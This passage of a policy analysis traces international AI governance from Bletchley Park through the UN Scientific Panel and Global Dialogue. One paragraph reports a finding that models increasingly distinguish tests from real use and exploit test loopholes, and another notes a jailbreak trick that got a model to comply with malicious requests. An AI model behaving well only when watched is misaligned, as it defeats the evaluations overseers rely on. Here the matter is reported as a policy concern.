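A government that wants common rules can easily see interoperability as a way to avoid them, because a state can support it without changing its laws. The texts give some grounds for that reading. The G7 wrote that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches", and in resolution 78/265 the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI while "implementing their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". Countries without testing laboratories have another reason to be suspicious, because in practice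 they would be accepting other countries' tests and judgments about what is worth testing.

Supporters see interoperability as protection against conflicting rules. Majed Al Mesmar of the United Arab Emirates and Anne Bouverot of France, who co-chaired an earlier AI governance meeting in Geneva, wrote in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025) that interoperable policy frameworks "prevent fragmentation". A shared measurement also makes it easier to argue about a common limit later.

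Who is right depends on the risk. If Norland tolerates biased hiring software, most of the victims are Norlanders, and Sudland can reasonably accept the difference. If Norland tolerates a model that helps people make nerve agents, Sudland's stricter limit gives its citizens little protection, because an attacker can use the model in Norland. Interoperable tests are therefore a poor substitute for common limits on the risks that worried governments most at Bletchley Park.

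### Cooperation

Every text in the table includes some form of cooperation, but governments have meant quite different things by it. In 2019 the OECD asked governments to work together to advance its principles, share knowledge and develop common standards. The 2024 revision changed that recommendation only by replacing "metrics" with "indicators".

UNESCO addressed the gap between rich and poor countries, writing that the most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". At Bletchley, cooperation mainly meant studying the risks of frontier AI together, although governments also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

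In the General Assembly, this second theme became the main one. The first decision listed in the American resolution, 78/265, is a promise to bridge the divides in AI and other digital technology. The Chinese resolution, 78/311, is almost entirely about helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and finance. China's UN ambassador called the American resolution "more general" and said his own focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese text.

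Both resolutions support technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns advanced chips or models can refuse to share them. The countries with the most to share therefore gave up very little by agreeing.

### What the UN means by "safe, secure and trustworthy"

The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", though the phrase sounds like a summary of it. The phrase appeared in a draft of the G7's Hiroshima principles, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, and in the title of President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The United States then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote.

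The Assembly defined the phrase in the resolution's preamble to cover non-military AI systems from pre-design to decommissioning. The systems must be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, responsible, protective of privacy and oriented towards sustainable development, and they must fully respect human rights and international law.

Very little of that is about danger in the Bletchley sense. An AI assistant on a government benefits website that understands only the national language fails the UN standard because it is not inclusive, even though it will never help anyone build a weapon. A reliable, multilingual and well-documented model that can also guide an amateur through making a pathogen would have been a main concern at Bletchley Park, but the Assembly could condemn it only through broad words such as "responsible".

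In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly does note that AI without proper safeguards could increase the risk of accidents and of "compound threats from malicious actors". It also encourages users and outsiders to report misuse. But the resolution does not mention catastrophic harm, frontier models or loss of control. Although the American representative spoke of the "existential challenges" of AI when introducing the text, as the United Nations reported, the resolution contains no language that strong.

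Later UN texts define "safe, secure and trustworthy" even less fully. In resolution 78/311 the UN General Assembly repeated the definition but left out privacy, responsibility and sustainable development. In resolution 79/325 it made "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems the first of the Dialogue's seven subjects without defining them. Delegates in Geneva could therefore discuss nerve agents, language barriers or electricity for data centres under that subject.

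The UN had good reasons to adopt a broad definition of safety. Most countries deal more with AI in schools, clinics and welfare offices than with frontier models, and many would not have supported a text that addressed remote catastrophes but offered them nothing. But as a result, 193 countries have endorsed a standard of safety without agreeing on what to do about the most dangerous systems.

### What came from Bletchley

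The timing rules out much of the influence that people attribute to Bletchley. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit, but its committee had approved the new wording on 16 October. The 2024 revision of the OECD's AI Principles grew out of a review that the OECD had ordered in 2019, to be done within five years. Some of the revised wording may still reflect the debate at Bletchley Park, but the review would have taken place without the summit.

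General Assembly resolution 78/265 does not mention Bletchley, but this tells us little about whether Bletchley influenced it. The resolution doesn't mention the OECD or the G7 either, although its central phrase was already in the G7's text. It does refer to UNESCO's recommendation and to several UN bodies. UN drafters tend to cite UN documents, and a reference to a summit of 28 invited countries could have annoyed the countries left out.

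The ideas the Assembly left out matter more. Bletchley's most distinctive words were "frontier", "catastrophic" and "control", and the Assembly used none of them in the three AI resolutions from 2024 and 2025 discussed here. One phrase may echo Bletchley. There, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and in resolution 78/265 the Assembly wants organisations to share information in order to "identify, understand and act" on best practices. Britain and the United States sponsored the resolution, so their diplomats may have reused the phrase, though it no longer refers to frontier risk.

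Bletchley's influence is easier to see at the next AI summit, in Seoul. The leaders there wrote that they were "building on the work" of Bletchley, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes their text as a follow-on. This is unsurprising, since Seoul was the second meeting in the same series and all ten countries had also signed at Bletchley. The G7 also influenced the summits. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a phrase the summits had by then picked up from the G7.

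Bletchley's clearest addition was a role for governments in testing. Under the G7's code, developers arrange the tests, some of them by independent outsiders, and share information with public authorities where appropriate. The smaller group that met on the second day at Bletchley Park accepted that governments themselves had a growing role in evaluation. Six months later, leaders explicitly acknowledged that group's statement on testing in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), which was about cooperation among AI safety researchers. This was a direct reference to Bletchley on a point that the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 had not already settled.

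Bletchley also brought the G7's concerns about the most advanced models to a wider group that included China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, but those countries did not adopt the G7's more detailed requests to developers.

Neither addition had much influence at the UN. General Assembly resolution 78/265 encourages testing AI systems for risks before deployment, which is compatible with the Bletchley plan. But it does not specify who should do the testing, so a government can support the resolution and leave testing entirely to the companies.

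## What did the later AI summits and the safety institutes deliver?

Governments made only a few promises at Bletchley Park that an outsider could check. Britain commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, ten countries and the EU planned to build up their capacity to test models, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Nearly three years later, the report, the testing bodies and the summits all exist, though several have changed their name or purpose.

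### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by Bengio and 96 other experts, followed on 29 January 2025, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The team then decided that one report a year was too slow for the field and issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025 (PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025)). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

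Mila names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as the inspiration. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's writers have full discretion. Expert advisers nominated by governments give them only technical feedback, so the writers can publish a finding that a government dislikes. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, and the writers make no policy recommendations.

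*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 are all of the original Bletchley countries except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Bengio has said that American officials commented on drafts but declined to add their country's name to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international projects generally. The report does not depend on American support, but it no longer has the backing of the country where most leading developers are based.

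The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. This is partly because the UN's new Panel would cover the broader subjects. The Panel now studies the everyday harms that critics in 2023 said Bletchley neglected, but the report itself covers them less than it did.

Its main findings, based on evidence published before December 2025, include these:

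- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software.
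- Existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision.
- AI had not affected overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had started to fall in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

Some of these figures go out of date quickly. Tanner and colleagues report the UN Panel's estimate that the length of software task an agent can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a task length of half an hour at the end of 2025 would have grown to between 80 minutes and three hours by October 2026.

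Bengio and colleagues' most awkward finding for the Bletchley governments is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested would pass the kind of examination that governments planned at Bletchley Park. Bengio and colleagues argue for layers of protection, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

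The evidence that the report has influenced other experts is stronger than the evidence that it has influenced governments. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out model evaluations and "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. But the declaration that governments adopted in Delhi two weeks later mentions neither the report nor either practice. Bengio went on to co-chair the UN Panel, and Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 meeting whose participants thought the two reports had helped different forums converge on the same list of risks. That is a real achievement for a summit promise, but it falls short of a government changing a rule because of the report.

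The report's funding is also insecure, because a future British minister could end the series by cutting one budget. Britain commissions the report and owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for the British government's AI Security Institute.

### Governments that test AI models

Britain would probably have built its AI Safety Institute without the Declaration. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, though preparing for the summit may have hurried him. The United States announced its own institute on the first day of the summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of the British sum.

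The summit is more likely to have influenced the governments that set up institutes later. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had all joined the Bletchley testing plan, and each created its first such institute in 2024. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. These governments may have been copying Britain rather than keeping a promise, but summits are one place where governments learn about policies to copy.

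Some of the companies that had promised at Bletchley Park to allow testing before release did so. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its public release.

In the o1 test, for example, the American team set the model 40 hacking exercises from public competitions, among other tasks. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers had limited time, and they did not say whether OpenAI should have released the model. Governments had tested o1 before release, as they planned at Bletchley Park, but customers could not read the findings until about two weeks after OpenAI put it on sale that December.

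Britain and the United States then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also gave it the job of resisting foreign rules he considered burdensome to American companies.

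Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests, because it had always worked on weapons and cyberattacks. The American institute changed more. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8%. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, outsiders can try to repeat the test. But at Bletchley Park governments had planned to examine models built in their own countries and share the results with importers. CAISI was testing a foreign rival's product after release, and the US government had a commercial interest in the outcome.

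CAISI still tests models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. Tanner and colleagues list no agreements with Amazon Web Services, Inflection, Meta or Mistral, which also joined the Bletchley plan. An American executive order of June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

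Governments also linked the institutes to one another. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. All the members except Kenya had been part of the Bletchley testing plan, and China was not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They wanted to learn how much small differences in set-up affect scores, which laboratories need to know before they can rely on each other's results. Using a model that Meta had already published made the exercise easier, but it also meant that nobody had to share confidential information.

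In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits their work, which has mostly been comparing methods. It also reflects the limits of their agreement, since each country still decides which models it tests, what it publishes and whether a bad result has consequences. Participants in the July meeting wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, so that a model's developer and one friendly government would not be the only ones with knowledge of it.

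### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

While the technical work continued, safety became a smaller part of the summits.

| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, later 29 and the EU | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, and a separate statement by ministers | 10 countries and the EU for the Declaration; 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement | One of three goals, beside innovation and inclusivity |
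| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States or Britain | One of several priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | The word does not appear |

The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain held largely online, was the closest to a direct continuation of Bletchley. Companies made their safety pledges there. Ministers set out to define, in time for the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement.

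The thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and given more attention to investment, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The signatories, who included China and India, praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but made no new safety commitment of comparable precision. The Straits Times attributed the general tone to the French hosts but mainly blamed American pressure for pushing talk of risk and international governance into side discussions. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

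The United States published no formal explanation for staying out, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit left little doubt about its reasons. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off in the long term, which listeners took as a reference to China.

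Britain said nothing at first. A government spokesperson then explained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. This was nearly the opposite of the American objection, since Vance feared too much international governance.

A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which makes the British explanation harder to accept at face value. That text contains even less on global governance and nothing on national security, so Britain should have had more trouble signing it if vagueness had been the real obstacle in Paris. The American signature is easier to understand. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, announced at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*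 (2026)), and his government could endorse the Declaration the next day because it contained no global governance measures.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments mostly "recognise" the importance of something or "take note" of an initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared library of tools for trustworthy systems. The Declaration changes the UN's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to "secure, trustworthy and robust". The words "safety" and "regulation" do not appear in it, although NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* credited it with a strong emphasis on both.

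Press reports also disagree about how many countries signed, but the numbers can be reconciled. The Indian government counted 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farming regions. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 (Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). The embassy's list of 89 includes Bangladesh but not the other two. About 118 countries took part in the summit (The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*), so roughly three in four endorsed the declaration.

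Companies made two voluntary commitments in Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which would help economists study the effect on jobs, and to test their models better in under-represented languages and cultures. Such testing has some value for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Swahili. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all".

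The business side went better. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI and related technology over two years. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

### A lost purpose or a wider membership

Critics argue that the summits have moved away from their original purpose. Bletchley's organisers wanted governments to confront dangers from the most capable models, but by 2026 the hosts had replaced that subject with adoption, skills and investment. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Dawn that the wide support for the New Delhi text, above all from the United States, showed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". The endorsers included Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran, Israel and the United States, which gives her argument some support because it suggests that the text demanded very little of anyone.

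The opposing argument begins with who was absent in 2023, when only three sub-Saharan countries signed at Bletchley Park. Ten appear on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Bernard Maissen, the Swiss official responsible for communications policy, told NDTV that a first summit in the Global South mattered because AI has to benefit everyone. In his New Delhi speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)). For a health ministry that cannot afford the computing power to run any advanced model, access is the more urgent problem. In his foreword to the safety report, Vaishnaw similarly tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and to the readiness of public institutions.

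Both sides are right about the facts, but the larger group did not have to settle for a weaker text. All 193 UN members had accepted resolution 78/265 in March 2024, and its wording on testing and human rights is firmer than anything in the Delhi text. The American government sponsored that resolution, but by 2026 a new administration was rejecting global governance outright.

Hosts and guests had other reasons for moving away from safety. France and India both wanted investment, and India wanted to speak for countries that Bletchley had mostly left out. The G7, a much smaller group whose membership has not changed, shifted in the same way. Lawfare described its leaders as scaling back their concern with safety in favour of prosperity, and at their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, they adopted nine declarations without mentioning their own Hiroshima Process. The wider membership of the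 AI summits is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the summits' shift. They could have addressed what the newcomers wanted, such as computing power and better AI performance in their languages, in the same document as the Seoul thresholds.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Swiss government has made safe use a priority again, alongside prosperity for all, and has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations. People consulted for the *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, were frustrated that summits produce principles but no implementation. The Swiss hosts could respond by taking up the task that ministers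 set in Seoul and left unfinished in Paris, which was to agree on when a model becomes too dangerous to treat like any other product.

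## What is the UN Dialogue allowed to do?

Governments can use the UN Dialogue to discuss nearly every civilian aspect of AI, but they cannot use it to make rules or check whether anyone follows them. The General Assembly settled the Dialogue's purpose, length and documents before the first meeting, so its Co-Chairs have much less freedom than the host of an AI summit, who can change the summit's subject, as France and India did.

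### Seven proposals and two new bodies

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened his advisory body on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, so the UN process did not grow out of the summit. According to the United Nations, he chose 39 members from 33 countries and gave them a year. They released their final report on 19 September 2024.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, and an exchange where standards bodies would compare their definitions of terms such as "fairness". It also proposed a network of training centres, a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power and data, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six. It did not propose a regulator. Its members wrote that AI might one day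 require "harder functions" such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, but they were wary of how hard it is in practice to build large international institutions.

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* three days after the report came out, so the final report can have had little effect on the Compact's wording, though the Advisory Body had published an interim version in December 2023. Governments committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue, but they reduced most of the other proposals to requests. They asked Guterres to develop voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building, taking the proposed fund into account. They called on standards bodies to collaborate and asked for a working group on data governance. Instead of an AI office, they asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate digital policy as a whole. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue obliges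 a rich country to pay for anything or share its technology, which probably helps explain why governments accepted them.

### What delegates can discuss

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a platform to discuss cooperation and share good practice. It named seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- capacity gaps, including the lack of computing power and skills in developing countries
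- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability and compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Assembly also gave the whole meeting the purpose of helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other matters, and helping close digital divides between and within countries. A minister who wants affordable computing power can appeal to that purpose, while one who worries about models that help people make pathogens has to rely on the first subject in the list. But the list is open-ended, because the Assembly introduced it with "including", and the two Co-Chairs choose each year's main topics. Nothing in the resolution stops them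 from giving a whole session to catastrophic risk.

Delegates have little time for any of this. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and the programme must include speeches by senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, their speeches would take nearly ten hours. In two six-hour days, that would leave a little over two hours for everything else.

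The UN also has to run both bodies on its existing resources, and it was already cutting its workforce in 2025. The UN's digital office, which has a central role in running them, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, an analysis by the Global Solutions Initiative, a think tank.

Voluntary contributions can help fill the gap, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. An AI company could help pay for a meeting about how governments should regulate AI companies. The resolution's only safeguard against undue influence is that donors' contributions must be public.

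### Military AI, rules and monitoring

The Assembly limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so neither covers autonomous weapons or military targeting systems. The United Nations had already applied the same limit to the whole Compact.

This limit is hard to apply, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. During the negotiations, the British digital rights group Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the exclusion could leave out many such systems despite their clear effects on human rights. For example, delegates may discuss criminals who shut down a hospital's computers using a model that finds weaknesses in software. But if a foreign army uses the same model against the same hospital, that army's government could object that the subject is outside the Dialogue's scope.

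Even on civilian AI, the Dialogue has no power over anyone. The resolution has 12 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or requests something. None of them allows the Dialogue to adopt rules, inspect a company or review a country's laws. Governments don't have to report to it either, even on whether they have followed the Assembly's 2024 call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

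The Advisory Body had suggested a modest step towards monitoring, in which governments would voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Assembly left this out. A minister can still describe an incident in a speech, but nobody has the job of collecting such accounts and comparing them from year to year.

The Assembly required only one document from the first Dialogue, the Co-Chairs' summary. The Co-Chairs of the second must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. A more ambitious plan was scaled back to this task.

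### What changed between the drafts

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiations (Spanish foreign ministry, *Artificial Intelligence*). Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), already described the Dialogue's outputs as "non-binding", so governments did not bargain away any binding powers later. The ambassadors then issued a first draft and four revisions between March and July 2025. The table compares the last three revisions with the final text.

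| Issue | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to follow the Dialogues | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A separate resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", after consultations |
| Subjects | Six | Seven, with open-source AI added | Seven | Seven |
| Capacity gaps | Two words | Detail on computing power and skills | Same detail | Same detail |
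| Non-military limit | Mentioned as a limit of the Compact | Applies to the resolution | Also applies to the Panel's and Dialogue's activities | Same as revision 4 |
| Panel members' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
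| Whose nominations deserve "due consideration" | Those of states and others | Those of states and others | No mention | Those of states |

The top row shows the biggest loss. Under the third revision, the UN General Assembly would have adopted a resolution on AI governance before it reviewed the Compact in 2027. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes this idea as contentious. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and campaign groups could then endorse.

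The two ambassadors called the fourth revision the final draft. Their *Letter from the co-facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025) put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go through unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government probably did object, because the draft that reached the Assembly a month later contained neither the declaration nor the word "negotiations". Consultations can be much looser than negotiations, and the Assembly did not specify what form the common understandings should take.

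Not all supporters of strong AI governance wanted a text negotiated by governments alone. Global Partners Digital had urged the Dialogue to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes" because it feared that governments would dominate the process. The adopted text partly meets that concern, since the Co-Chairs must take account of contributions from outside government. But when the declaration was dropped, companies and campaign groups lost the right to endorse the result.

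Developing countries gained some wording. The Group of 77 and China had refused to support the second revision, which mentioned "capacity gaps" without elaborating. The fuller version, three weeks later, covers access to AI applications, computing power and skills. But its wording is almost identical to what governments had already agreed in the Compact, and it refers to using "existing" UN programmes. The change gave the subject more prominence but no new money. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, warned other countries not to mistake its "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on its core priorities (UN Press' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

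The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the Assembly's records, its president submitted the draft. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* mistakenly says the United States sponsored the resolution alongside 123 other countries. That figure belongs to resolution 78/265, the American text of March 2024, as PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts* reported at the time.

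### The design of the Panel

Governments argued about who should choose the Panel's experts. In the first draft, Guterres would have appointed a committee of 20 experts to run the Panel, and the Assembly would have elected 40 more people to assist them (CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025)). The first revision replaced this with a single group of 40 and an independent appointment committee. Half of that committee would have come from governments' nominees and half from Guterres.

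The second revision removed the committee, a change that Global Partners Digital called "a clear regression" towards control by states. The criticism was only partly right. Under the final text, governments can nominate people, but Guterres runs the open call and draws up the list of 40 names he recommends, which the Assembly then votes to appoint.

The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and UN employees cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, so no single country, university or company can fill the Panel. The fourth revision limited only affiliations, so it would have allowed a dozen Americans from different universities to serve together.

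Candidates for the Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and must keep doing so if appointed. The second revision only encouraged disclosure, although it also covered "potential and perceived" conflicts. The Assembly did not say who should examine the disclosures or what should happen to a member with a serious conflict. It also did not require the disclosures to be public, although it did require this for donors' contributions to the Panel.

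Every year the Panel must produce a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that a common safeguard against hacking failed in 30 of 100 tests and that a costlier one failed in five. A government could use those figures when writing a law, but the Panel could not tell it to require the costlier safeguard. The Panel has no power to set rules or enforce standards, according to *Putting humans at the centre* (2026), a UN News article carried by Global Issues.

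The report must also draw on existing research. In their first outline, the two ambassadors proposed that the Panel scan for future developments, give early warnings and start its own research on capacity gaps, but the final text includes none of these tasks. The Panel can still write short briefs on particular themes, which might serve as warnings, but it has no right to demand information from anyone. This is a serious limitation, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their newest models and decide what to publish.

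Governments don't approve the Panel's report. Its co-chairs can hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the experts decide what to write. The Assembly did not specify how they should decide this. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, contrasts this with the UN's scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity, where all member states together set the rules on conflicts of interest and on drafting and approving reports. The AI Panel's chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves.

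This arrangement protects the Panel from governments that might weaken its findings, but it makes the Panel's independence harder for outsiders to verify. In July 2026, after the Panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that it remained unclear how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The Panel could address much of this criticism by publishing its procedures, as Britain's representative had asked in February.

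### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. It included two Americans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Two was the most any country could have.

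The United States nevertheless asked for a recorded vote on 12 February. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The remaining 72 member states did not vote, so only about three-fifths of the UN's members voted for the appointments.

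Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, an expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine abstained on all 40 names to express its objection. The case also shows a weakness in the conflict-of-interest rule, which requires candidates to disclose such links but still lets them serve.

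The American representative's complaint was much broader. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so the complaint misdescribes resolution 79/325. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since an earlier draft had provided for a full resolution on AI governance.

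The United States could have raised this objection six months earlier, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on AI without a vote. That same morning, the American delegation was willing to stand alone on a different text, about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It demanded a vote on that text and cast the only vote against it. Letting the AI resolution pass did not commit the United States to anything, because no government has to declare its support when the Assembly adopts a text without a vote.

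The Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs on 3 March. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly and could not prevent the appointments. It can still refuse to contribute money or information, which the Panel cannot compel it to provide.

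## What did the first UN Dialogue produce?

The UN spent six months preparing for the two-day meeting in Geneva. From January 2026 it consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners online and in regional meetings, and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology and coordinated the meeting's secretariat with UNESCO.

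### What people wanted from the Dialogue

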